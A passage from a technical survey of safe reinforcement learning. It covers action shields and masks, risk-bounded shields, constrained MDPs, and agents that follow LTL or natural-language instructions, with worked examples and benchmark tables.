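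A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. For example, if the agent in cell 3 on the ordinary floor proposes "east", the post-posed shield might execute "west" instead. A post-posed shield also works on an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

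With a preemptive shield, Q-learning needs one small change. The table still has an entry for "east, from cell 3", but the agent never tries that move, so the entry keeps its initial value. The ordinary update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, and could therefore use a number that no experience supports. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the update uses only the allowed actions:

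r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ ranging over the allowed actions in s′

When a post-posed shield replaces the agent's proposed action "east" with "west", the designer has to decide what the agent learns about "east". The agent can receive a penalty for proposing "east", so that it learns to avoid the action without violating the constraint. Or it can credit "east" with the reward that "west" earned. It then never learns the difference between the two actions, which does no harm while the shield is active.

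The convergence argument for Q-learning also holds with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an MDP. This requires the agent to observe the shield's state where this matters, and the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-posed shields in two gridworlds. The agent could rank up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. In the larger grid, where another robot circled the centre, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the optimal path. In a driving task, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance.

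Replacing disallowed actions can also keep an agent from learning its task. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) trained agents with continuous actions to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the ten runs it shows for each method, the agents that could choose only allowed actions reached the goal safely, while the agent whose disallowed actions were replaced never reached it.

### Permissions that depend on the past

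Building a model of the environment can be difficult. The shield's size and the time needed to build it can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as Alechina (2023) notes in *Pure Past Action Masking*. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid the game. The designer writes a formula φₐ for each action a, and the agent may take a only if φₐ is true of the history. The formulas use the past-looking logic, so the mask only has to store which parts of them were true one step earlier.

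In an earlier workshop paper, the group called such masks preemptive restraining bolts. As with a restraining bolt, the formulas can include facts that the agent cannot sense. But Varricchione and colleagues give the agent the truth value of every part of every formula, not just a progress signal. This avoids the problem with the restraining bolt theorem, where a hidden fact such as a guest's age could predict what would happen next, but it also means that the robot learns the guest's age.

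One test of the mask used the cocktail party's serving rules, with four guests instead of two. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the median number of violations with a restraining bolt was 164.5, while an agent with the mask cannot commit any. The masked agent also learned to complete all the deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

In a second test, a boat earned a reward for passing checkpoints clockwise, but an ordinary Q-learning agent sailed back and forth over a single checkpoint. A mask then let the boat move west only if its last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, and applied similar rules to the other directions. This forced the boat round the track, and the agent learned the optimal route even though the reward function was still flawed.

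A mask does not look ahead, however. On the steep floor, suppose a designer forbids every move that ends on the decoration. The agent may still enter cell 3, where the mask forbids every move. Varricchione and colleagues assume that some action is always available, which leaves the designer to make sure of it. Their own formulas for the water tank show how easily this goes wrong. With Y φ for "φ was true one step earlier", the two permissions are:

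- open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → Y closed ∧ Y Y closed)
- close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → Y open ∧ Y Y open)

Suppose the tank holds 4 litres and the valve has been open for a while. The mask allows the agent to close the valve, and a litre flows out. The agent may now neither keep the valve closed, because the level is below 4 litres, nor open it, because it has been closed for only one second. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield would let the valve stay closed, since the tank would still hold a litre after two more seconds.

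The limits of 93 and 4 should apply only to changing the valve's setting, with looser limits for leaving it alone:

- open: (open ∧ level ≤ 97) ∨ (level ≤ 93 ∧ closed ∧ Y closed ∧ Y Y closed)
- close: (closed ∧ level ≥ 2) ∨ (level ≥ 4 ∧ open ∧ Y open ∧ Y Y open)

These formulas leave at least one action available in every situation, but all four numbers depend on how fast water flows in and out, so the designer needs a model of the tank even though the software does not. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can reproduce any shield if the mask's formulas may refer to the state of the shield's model. According to Alechina, the formulas this requires can be very large.

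### Shields that tolerate some risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. Suppose the only coffee machine is in cell 2, and a move east from cell 1 has a 1 per cent chance of carrying the agent on to the steep cell. The shield blocks the move, so the agent never gets coffee.

Koenighofer and colleagues demonstrate a milder version with a simulated delivery drone in a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building. With shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent chance of a crash within 20 steps, it took a shorter route between the buildings. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

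Such a shield allows an action if the probability of an accident stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Because the shield applies the threshold separately at each step, the total risk over an episode can exceed it. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the shield allows every trip to the coffee machine, because each has a 1 per cent risk of breaking the decoration. An agent that makes 100 trips in one episode has a 63 per cent chance of breaking it.

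In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They applied several shields to agents trained to pursue reward without regard to safety, and limited the probability of an accident to 20 per cent. The local shield in the table blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable probability of an accident by more than a set amount. Each entry gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

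| Task | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Local shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slippery corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% allowed | 12.5%, 74% allowed | 12.5%, 94% allowed |
| serving requests on a battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 6.2%, 87% allowed |
| drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24.0%, 100% allowed | 16.0%, 54% allowed |
| drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 19.7%, 73% allowed |

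The zero-risk shield blocked 98 per cent of actions in the corridor, even though the unshielded agent already met the limit. On the battery task and the small drone map, the local shield had no effect, and the agent exceeded the limit. The local shield did better on the large drone map, but this is not guaranteed.

Heck and colleagues devised the online shield, which starts as a zero-risk shield. After each episode, it begins to allow the risky choices the agent proposed if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. It therefore blocks every new risky choice the first time, and it may need to store many histories.

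Heck and colleagues prove with a small example that no shield of this kind can be both safe and free of unnecessary restrictions. Suppose a lift takes the agent to one of two floors with equal probability, and each floor has a shortcut that always breaks a decoration. The probability of breaking a decoration must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that uses the shortcut on only one of the floors is acceptable, whichever floor it is. But a shield that allows both of these policies also allows an agent to use both shortcuts, which breaks a decoration every time. This is because, when the agent is on the first floor, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the second.

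Making the agent declare its plan avoids this problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent also chooses how much budget it will have in each possible next state, and the expected budget may not exceed its current one. Before taking the lift, for example, it could assign a budget of 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, for an expected budget of 0.5. This scheme allows all safe policies and no others. It does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which covers shields that receive only the history and the choice of action.

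In the coffee example, a budget of 0.05 drops to about 0.040 after the first successful trip, because 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.040 = 0.05. After five trips it is about 0.001, which is enough for a sixth only if the agent makes that trip with a probability of no more than about 10 per cent.

These calculations require the true probabilities. A designer who estimates the risk by watching 100 moves from cell 1 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident, and a shield built on the resulting estimate of zero would allow unlimited trips. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute the shield for the highest risk that is plausible given the data. After 100 moves without an accident, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent at a confidence level of 95 per cent, so a budget of 0.05 would allow one trip.

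In experiments, these shields kept agents safe and allowed higher returns as the number of samples grew, while a state-of-the-art shield based on single estimates could violate the limit. However, the samples have to come from a simulator or earlier operation, and the shield provides no protection while they are being collected.

### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained MDP has a second signal, the cost cₜ, beside the reward. The designer sets a limit d, and the problem is to

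maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where both sums run over an episode. The designer does not need a model, only a way to recognise harm and score it. If the cost is 1 for an accident that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is simply the probability of an accident.

For other costs, the limit can permit more than a designer expects. Suppose a broken decoration costs 10 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per episode. A policy that breaks a decoration once in 100 episodes has an expected cost of 10/100 = 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint. A policy that scratches the floor in every episode, at a cost of 0.1 each time, has the same expected cost and also satisfies it.

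The usual training method combines the two signals using a multiplier λ ≥ 0. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which uses it as one of several baselines for a robot that may refuse commands, gives the objective as

maximise E[Σ rₜ] − λ (E[Σ cₜ] − d)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost. Lagrangian training adjusts λ along with the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (E[Σ cₜ] − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. The penalty grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks while it is under it. In effect, the method searches automatically for the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues first chose by hand for their merchant.

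Suppose the agent can take a short route with an average return of 0.8 that breaks a decoration in 20 per cent of episodes, or a long route with an average return of 0.6 that never does. Each broken decoration has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.05, and η is 0.5. The short route is better while 0.8 − 0.2λ > 0.6, which means while λ is below 1. If λ starts at 0, it increases by 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.075 per update, so the agent breaks decorations at four times the permitted rate for the first 14 rounds of training.

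At 1.05, the penalty is large enough that the agent switches to the long route. Then λ falls by 0.025 per update until the agent prefers the short route again. In the long run the agent takes the short route about a quarter of the time, which meets the limit exactly. But each individual policy during training has an accident rate of either 20 per cent or zero, so a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a policy with a 20 per cent accident rate.

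In practice, the algorithm also has to estimate the expected cost from recent episodes. If an accident with a cost of 10 happens once in 100 episodes and each estimate averages 20 episodes, about 82 per cent of the estimates are zero. The others are at least 0.5, five times the limit of 0.1. The penalty therefore drifts down most of the time and occasionally jumps. Lagrangian methods often work well but, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, they cannot guarantee safety at any particular time.

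### Training with a filter and acting without one

Each kind of signal requires different knowledge from the designer and gives different protection during training:

| Signal | What the designer must know | During training |
|---|---|---|
| penalty or restraining bolt | how to recognise a violation, and how large the penalty must be | the agent commits violations and learns from them |
| limit on expected cost | how to score harm, and what average is acceptable | the agent may exceed the limit until the penalty has adjusted |
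| pure-past mask | when each action is safe | no violations, if the formulas are correct and always leave an action |
| shield | everything in the environment that affects safety, or enough data to bound it | no violations, or a bounded risk, if the model is correct |

The methods also differ in how the agent behaves if someone later switches them off. A penalty or cost limit changes the values or policy the agent learns, so the agent still tends to avoid the harm. An agent trained with a mask or a preemptive shield has no experience of the forbidden actions, so its behaviour may depend on how the designer initialised its value table.

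Suppose the agent in cell 3 on the ordinary floor is five steps from its goal and receives −1 for every step. With γ = 0.9, its best allowed action has a value of about −4.1. The entry for "east" is still 0 because the agent has never tried it, so once the shield is off, "east" looks like the best action and the agent steps onto the decoration. If the agent instead receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for other steps, its best allowed action has a value of about 0.66, and the agent avoids the decoration only because the untried entry happens to be lower.

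Whether an agent trained with a post-posed shield learns to avoid unsafe actions depends on how it updated the actions it proposed. Suppose the agent proposed "east" and the shield replaced it with "west". If "east" received the reward for "west", the agent has no reason to prefer "west". If the agent received a penalty for proposing "east", it has probably learned not to propose it. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

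The reward alone may give the agent no reason to stick to permitted actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* tests a simulated walking robot whose permitted actions must satisfy a limit on power. An agent trained with standard PPO and no limit earned slightly more reward than an agent trained with one of the masks, but only 0.05 per cent of the unrestricted agent's actions would have been permitted.

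## Formal instructions as an input to the policy

The agents described so far train for one task or a fixed handful of tasks, and a designer usually has to retrain them for a new one. A specification-conditioned policy instead takes a formula specifying the task as input, along with the environment state, and trains on many formulas. The aim is zero-shot generalisation, the ability to carry out a new formula without further training.

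This kind of training takes less human work with a formal language, because a program can generate millions of random formulas and automatically check whether the agent has satisfied them. With English instructions, someone would have to write a reward function for every sentence in the training set. Researchers mainly disagree about how much of the formula the network should have to interpret and how much an algorithm should work out beforehand.

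### Rewriting the formula after each step

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) leaves most of the interpretation of LTL formulas to the network. At the start of each training episode, a program draws a random formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula and −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and either outcome ends the episode.

This reward depends on the history, so the agent again needs a progress signal. The number of an automaton state is enough when there is only one task, but state 1 of one automaton has nothing to do with state 1 of another. A policy for many tasks needs a signal that has the same meaning in all of them. Vaezipoor and colleagues use the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. They compute it with formula progression, a procedure that rewrites the formula after each step according to the set σ of events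 that are true:

- prog(σ, p) is true if the event p is in σ, and false otherwise.
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ), and prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The office automaton came from the same kind of rewriting, but progression rewrites the formula only for labels that occur, so nobody has to build the automaton.

Take the instruction φ = ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), which means "get coffee and then reach the office, without breaking a decoration on the way". Suppose the first label is {c}. The rule for "until" has two halves:

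1. The right-hand side, c ∧ (¬d U o), progresses to ¬d U o. This is because c is true, while o is still false and d is false.
2. The left-hand side, ¬d, is true, so the whole formula φ remains as an alternative.

The result is (¬d U o) ∨ φ. Any trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ¬d U o, so this simplifies to ¬d U o. An empty label then leaves the formula unchanged, {o} turns it into "true" and gives a reward of 1, and {d} turns it into "false" and gives a reward of −1. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy using only the environment state and the remaining formula can earn as much reward as one that remembers the whole history.

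The earlier formula for the errand, G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o), would not work here. After the delivery it progresses to G ¬d, which never progresses to true because the agent could always break a decoration later. So the agent could receive −1 for a broken decoration but never 1 for a delivery. More generally, progression can reward only formulas that can be permanently satisfied in a finite number of steps, as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains.

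A graph neural network encodes the remaining formula for the policy. It represents the formula as a tree, with operators such as U at the branching points and events at the ends, and passes information up the tree until the root holds a summary. The network can learn part of this encoding before it enters any real environment, by training in a toy world where each action makes one event true.

Vaezipoor and colleagues tested the method in LetterWorld, a grid of 49 cells where each of 12 letters appears twice. The agent had to visit letters in given orders while avoiding others. The training formulas contained up to two sequences that the agent could work on in parallel, with a nesting depth of up to 3. The tests included formulas with a depth of up to 6 or with three parallel sequences. These are the average rewards over 30 training runs:

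| Agent | Formulas like those in training | Longer sequences | More parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph network, with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| recurrent network, with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| recurrent network, without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| short-sighted agent | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Progression made the largest difference. The graph network also handled sequences twice as deep as those in training, but extra parallel sequences were much harder. The average reward is the success rate minus the violation rate, so an average of 0.57 means the agent succeeded in at most 79 per cent of those episodes.

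### A subgoal behind a locked door

For each event, the short-sighted agent in the table observed only whether making the event true now would advance the formula, have no effect or make the formula impossible to satisfy. This information is easier to learn from than a whole formula, and the agent improved quickly at first, but it could not prepare for anything beyond the next step.

Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Each room has a blue square. One also has a red square and the other a green one. The instruction is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. A short-sighted agent is told only to go to a blue square in both cases, so it picks the right room only half the time. An agent that reads the whole formula can always succeed. The short-sighted options in HRM made the coffee errand slower, but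 here an agent that picks the wrong room can't finish the task.

### From an automaton to a list of subgoals

The network in LTL2Action has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean from rewards alone. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) avoids this by giving the policy a list of subgoals that an algorithm extracts from an automaton.

The algorithm first converts the formula to a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts those that keep returning to an accepting state. It then searches for paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. For each transition on a path, it records which labels the agent should reach and which it should avoid. In the office automaton, the path from q0 through q1 to q2 gives:

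| Automaton state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | {c} | {d} |
| q1 | {o} | {d} |
| q2, from then on | any label that stays in q2 | {d} |

The policy receives this list as its input, and the algorithm computes a new list whenever the automaton changes state. If there are several paths, such as fetching coffee or mail, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value from its current position. Training does not require formulas, since a program can generate random lists and reward the agent for completing them.

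This approach can handle G ¬d, because the automaton stays in an accepting state as long as the agent avoids decorations. It also covers formulas such as F G a, "from some point on, a is always true". For these, the agent has an extra action that changes the automaton's state without affecting the environment. The agent uses this action to commit to keeping a true from then on.

Two other methods use automata. GCRL-LTL (Qiu and colleagues, 2023) searches the automaton for a good sequence of subgoals and passes them to a policy that can reach individual goals. RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to summarise whole automata, and the policy takes the summary as input. RAD-embeddings uses automata over finite traces, so it cannot represent tasks that go on forever.

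One of the LetterWorld test formulas is

((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F (e ∧ F (f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i)

The agent must reach h and later i. If it touches a, b, c or d before reaching h, it must also visit e, f and g in that order, so the sensible plan is to avoid those four letters. In a later comparison in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), DeepLTL satisfied this formula in 89 per cent of episodes and took 7 steps on average when it succeeded. GCRL-LTL satisfied it in 99 per cent but needed more than 25 steps, and LTL2Action satisfied it in 56 per cent.

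### Training on single subgoals

DeepLTL trains on lists up to a certain length, so longer lists fall outside its training data. GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues, addresses this by returning to a short-sighted policy that receives one "reach this, avoid that" pair at a time. Training covers every kind of pair, so a longer formula gives the policy more pairs in sequence but no new kinds of pair.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the policy observes. In ZoneEnv, a robot drives among coloured zones and has a separate ring of distance measurements for each colour. If the subgoal is "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", GenZ-LTL gives the policy the blue measurements as distances to the target. It merges the green and yellow measurements by keeping the smaller distance in each direction. The policy therefore never has to distinguish colours, and what it learns about driving around a green zone to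 a blue one also works with the colours swapped. This simplification requires the same kind of sensor for every event and a sensible way to merge the measurements.

GenZ-LTL treats the events to be avoided as a hard constraint. It limits the worst violation anywhere along the agent's path, whereas constrained MDPs limit the average cost over episodes. It learns a separate penalty multiplier for each state instead of a single λ. Unlike a shield, it does not block actions, so the trained policy can still violate the formula.

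If the agent takes too long to reach a subgoal, it tries another. Guo and colleagues tested this with ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) on maps where the blue and green zones never overlapped. The agent usually tried to reach blue and green at once, then switched to magenta after a time limit. The other methods tended to get stuck because they had no way to abandon a subgoal.

A harder LetterWorld formula required the agent to avoid j, b and d until it reached a, then avoid c until it reached f. After that it had to reach g and avoid d from there until it reached e. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes and never violated the formula. DeepLTL succeeded in 71 per cent and violated the formula in 3 per cent, so most of its failures came from running out of time. RAD-embeddings succeeded in 73 per cent but violated the formula in 17 per cent. LTL2Action violated it in 33 per cent,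 more often than it succeeded.

The differences in safety were larger for tasks without an end, where a small risk on each visit to a goal adds up. In ZoneEnv, one instruction was to keep visiting the blue and green zones while never touching yellow or magenta. Episodes were ten times as long as those in training, and GenZ-LTL violated the instruction in 7 per cent of them, GCRL-LTL in 37 per cent and DeepLTL in 39 per cent.

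### Several events at once

In LetterWorld and the standard ZoneEnv, at most one event is true at a time. When events can overlap, the number of possible labels, or sets of events true at the same time, grows quickly. Four independent events a, b, c and d give 16 labels. Suppose the automaton advances on {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL treats these as four separate items and has to learn what they have in common. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) replaces the four labels with the short formula a ∧ ¬c, which is true for exactly those labels. The policy can then use what it has learned about a and about c separately.

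In their workshop paper, Giuri and colleagues looked for short formulas among ready-made templates and processed the formulas with a graph network. A fuller version with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), finds the shortest formula with a standard algorithm from circuit design. It also replaces the graph network, which learned quickly in their tests but became unstable, with a new network called StructLTL. StructLTL combines the events in each "and" clause and then combines the clauses. It then adjusts its summary of the current subgoal to account for later subgoals, giving nearer ones more weight.

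Jackermeier and colleagues tested whether the policy really takes later subgoals into account by adding a trap to ZoneEnv. The robot's first visit to a purple zone removes every green zone until the episode ends. The table gives success rates:

| Instruction | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 90% | 51% | 95% |
| F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 77% | 49% | 95% |
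| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 58% | 25% | 84% |
| F purple ∧ F (red ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 47% | 13% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL's results are close to what coin tosses would give. For "purple and green, in either order", it has to choose green first, and if it picks whichever zone is easier to reach, it will be right about half the time. In the third task, purple is an alternative first to yellow and then to green, so the agent has to choose correctly by chance twice, with a probability of a quarter. In the last task it has to do so three times, with a probability of an eighth. Giving up on a subgoal after a time limit doesn't help, because the green zones do not come back.

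DeepLTL and StructLTL did better because they received the whole list of subgoals. When Jackermeier and colleagues gave StructLTL only the current subgoal, it learned quickly and then stopped improving, like Vaezipoor and colleagues' short-sighted agent.

In a second test environment, a simulated warehouse, events can overlap. The robot carries crates and vases between region A, region B and a door, and can hold a crate and a vase while standing in a region. GenZ-LTL merges sensors, which does not work here, so Jackermeier and colleagues tested a version without merging. For the last two tasks, they retrained the methods on conditions that combined at most two events, so that combinations of three were new.

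| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, no merging | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to A, pick up a crate, reach B | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| visit A, the door and B in order, carrying nothing before A | 36% | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| put a crate down in B without dropping it on the way | 41% | 67% | 6% | 95% |
| put a crate down in A and a vase at the door | 6% | 52% | 74% | 88% |
| carry a crate and a vase into A (new combination) | – | 78% | 77% | 97% |
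| as above, then put both down in A (new combination) | – | 4% | 59% | 96% |

StructLTL's advantage is greatest when a task depends on a combination of events. It came third on the second task. Many of the other methods' results varied widely between training runs. LTL2Action's 41 per cent, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 72 per cent.

Methods that use automata have a further drawback, because in the worst case the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. This was manageable in the warehouse, where building an automaton took about 0.4 seconds even for a formula with 12 nested steps, and the software does it only once per instruction.

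### Where generalisation fails

Each group tested its method on tasks that suit that method. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to make comparisons more systematic. Its 19 environment variants include LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot arm that moves its gripper among coloured regions. The same group also developed GenZ-LTL, so the benchmark is not independent of the methods it compares.

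The main test compares two kinds of formula. "Familiar" ones come from the distribution that generated the training formulas, while "unfamiliar" ones come from outside it and tend to have longer or differently nested sequences. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the violation rate:

| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
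| LetterWorld, familiar | 59%, 13% | 76%, 7% | 91%, 8% | 83%, 3% | 98%, 0% |
| LetterWorld, unfamiliar | 1%, 23% | 66%, 10% | 79%, 11% | 70%, 3% | 94%, 0% |
| ZoneEnv, familiar | 58%, 21% | 85%, 9% | 92%, 6% | 84%, 9% | 98%, 1% |
| ZoneEnv, unfamiliar | 4%, 40% | 63%, 11% | 69%, 15% | 71%, 13% | 96%, 1% |
| robot arm, familiar | 37%, 13% | 90%, 10% | 96%, 1% | 98%, 1% | 100%, 0% |
| robot arm, unfamiliar | 0%, 53% | 82%, 17% | 75%, 2% | 95%, 2% | 100%, 0% |

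LTL2Action succeeded on longer formulas in Vaezipoor and colleagues' tests, but those formulas had the same pattern as the training formulas, with more steps. Its performance collapses on the benchmark's unfamiliar formulas, which also combine operators in new ways, because a network that processes the formula's syntax has to generalize to each new arrangement. Methods that first turn the formula into subgoals lose less performance, and GenZ-LTL, whose individual subgoals are never new, loses almost none.

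Agents also fail in different ways. On unfamiliar formulas with the robot arm, RAD-embeddings failed in a quarter of episodes but violated the formula in only 2 per cent, so most of its failures were timeouts. GCRL-LTL failed less often, but almost all of its failures were violations. A designer might well prefer RAD-embeddings, despite its lower success rate, if the avoided region contains a person.

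GenZ-LTL's results are near-perfect partly because a short-sighted choice in these tests usually only adds steps, since reaching one zone does not lock a door or remove another. In Jackermeier and colleagues' version of ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of episodes on the five tasks where the purple trap mattered least, and often finished faster than StructLTL. On the three tasks that required planning around the trap, it succeeded in 49 to 65 per cent, while StructLTL succeeded in at least 92 per cent.

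GenZ-LTL also becomes less successful as formulas grow more complex. Guo and colleagues varied the number of subgoals and the number of letters to avoid at each step. With more letters to avoid, GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate but completed fewer tasks, and the other methods had many more violations. On endless tasks, such as repeatedly visiting five letters while avoiding six others, GenZ-LTL violated the formula in 3 per cent of episodes, compared with 37 per cent for DeepLTL and 56 per cent for GCRL-LTL.

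Teams of agents are harder still. Guo and colleagues gave several robots a joint formula and controlled each with a policy trained alone, while a central program tracked the team's progress. When the robots had to be in the same kind of zone at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 per cent of episodes and DeepLTL in 51 per cent. The policies could not communicate, so one robot could not decide to wait for another.

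All these tests also use a fixed vocabulary of events. A formula may combine familiar events in a new way, but the network has not learned the meaning of any event that never occurred in training. Vaezipoor and colleagues obtained some early positive results by describing each event with features instead of an arbitrary code, so that a new event could resemble known ones. Guo and colleagues still list adaptation to new events as an open problem.

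## Instructions in natural language and machines written by language models

Most people who would give a robot a task cannot write a temporal formula, but they can describe the task in a sentence. A designer can give the policy that sentence as input, in place of a formula. Alternatively, a translator, today usually a large language model, can turn the sentence into a formula or reward machine, and the agent can then train with the methods for formal specifications.

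Whether an instruction is translated into a reward machine or given directly to the policy affects what a person can check before training. A reward machine is usually short enough to read, and a person can run it on a few traces to see what it rewards. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, argue that auditors could therefore verify the reward logic before deployment and trace bad behaviour to a particular condition. If the policy reads the sentence itself, a person can still examine the wording, the training data and any program that scores success. But the policy's interpretation of a word such as "before" is spread across the network's weights, and a person can see it only in the trained agent's behaviour.

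### Policies that read the sentence

A policy of this kind has the form π(a | s, x), where x is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the sentence. Training must connect sentences with behaviour. In BabyAI, a gridworld with instructions such as "go to the red ball", a program in the simulator checks whether the agent has followed the instruction. Li and colleagues report that, in the original BabyAI experiments, existing learning methods needed a lot of experience and generalised poorly. Robot models such as RT-2 and π0 learn from recorded trajectories described in words. They don't need a hand-written reward function, but they need enormous datasets and tend to fail on tasks that are complex or unlike those in the data.

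A pretrained network can also compare the sentence with what the agent sees. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ARM-FM* with CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image. They rewarded the agent at each step according to how closely the current image matched a description of the finished task. The agent made no progress on any of the gridworld puzzles they tested, which they attribute to CLIP's trouble with spatial relations and abstract pictures. ReAct, a method that prompts a language model to reason in words as it acts, also made no progress on their three hardest puzzles.

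An agent may also finish its task but ignore a limit stated in the instruction. One of Li and colleagues' baselines gives some evidence on this, although its instructions were formulas, not English sentences. The agent moved around a grid of 64 cells with six coloured circles and triangles. It had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and always avoid triangles. The reward was 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it touched a triangle. The policy learned by imitating 5,000 trajectories of random actions, each paired with a formula that the trajectory satisfied.

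The network's average reward was −0.84, so it broke the rule in at least 84 per cent of episodes. The random trajectories it had imitated also averaged −0.84, so the instruction made no visible difference. Some of the training formulas involved avoiding things, but random behaviour probably taught the network very little about how to do that. The result is better evidence about imitation from poor data than about policies that take instructions in general.

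A shield or mask could enforce some limits regardless of how the policy interprets the instruction, but someone must first write those limits in a formal language.

### One sentence, two formulas

The instruction "get the coffee before the mail" is ambiguous. Let c mean that the agent gets the coffee and m that it gets the mail. The speaker may want both items, or may want only the coffee and be asking the agent to leave the mail alone until it has the coffee.

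| Formula | Meaning | {c}, ∅ | {c}, ∅, {m} | {m}, ∅, {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬m U c | get the coffee, and do not get the mail before then | yes | yes | no |
| (¬m U c) ∧ F m | get both, coffee first | no | yes | no |

The formulas differ on the trace {c}, ∅, where the agent gets the coffee and then does nothing. If satisfying the formula earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent trained on ¬m U c gets no reward for finding the mail. A designer who tests the formula only on a complete run, {c}, ∅, {m}, will not notice the problem, because that run satisfies both formulas.

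A program can find a trace that separates two formulas by running their automata side by side until only one of them accepts. The speaker can then choose between the formulas without knowing logic, by answering a question such as whether a robot that has fetched the coffee and stopped has done what they wanted.

Ambiguity also makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that the original evaluation of the translation tool nl2spec accepted only the expert's reading of an ambiguous sentence. Either formula for the coffee and mail could therefore be counted as an error, depending on the expert's reading. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which deals with logics for groups of agents, a translator must instead give all admissible readings of some requirements. This makes it harder to score well by guessing, but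 a person still has to choose a reading before an agent can train on it.

### How often the translation is right

A translator has to recover both the logic of a sentence and the events it refers to. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, measured these separately. One of their sentences mentions dropping off "the long chair" at the loading dock. The translator must recognise this phrase as an event, work out its place in the formula, and match it to the warehouse's own name for the event, deliver(bench, loading_dock). The table gives the best result for each part of the process in three simulated settings:

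| Part of the process | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding the phrases that describe events (average overlap with the correct phrases) | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| writing the formula, with the phrases already marked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| matching every event in a sentence to the right name | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| whole process | 54% | 60% | 46% |

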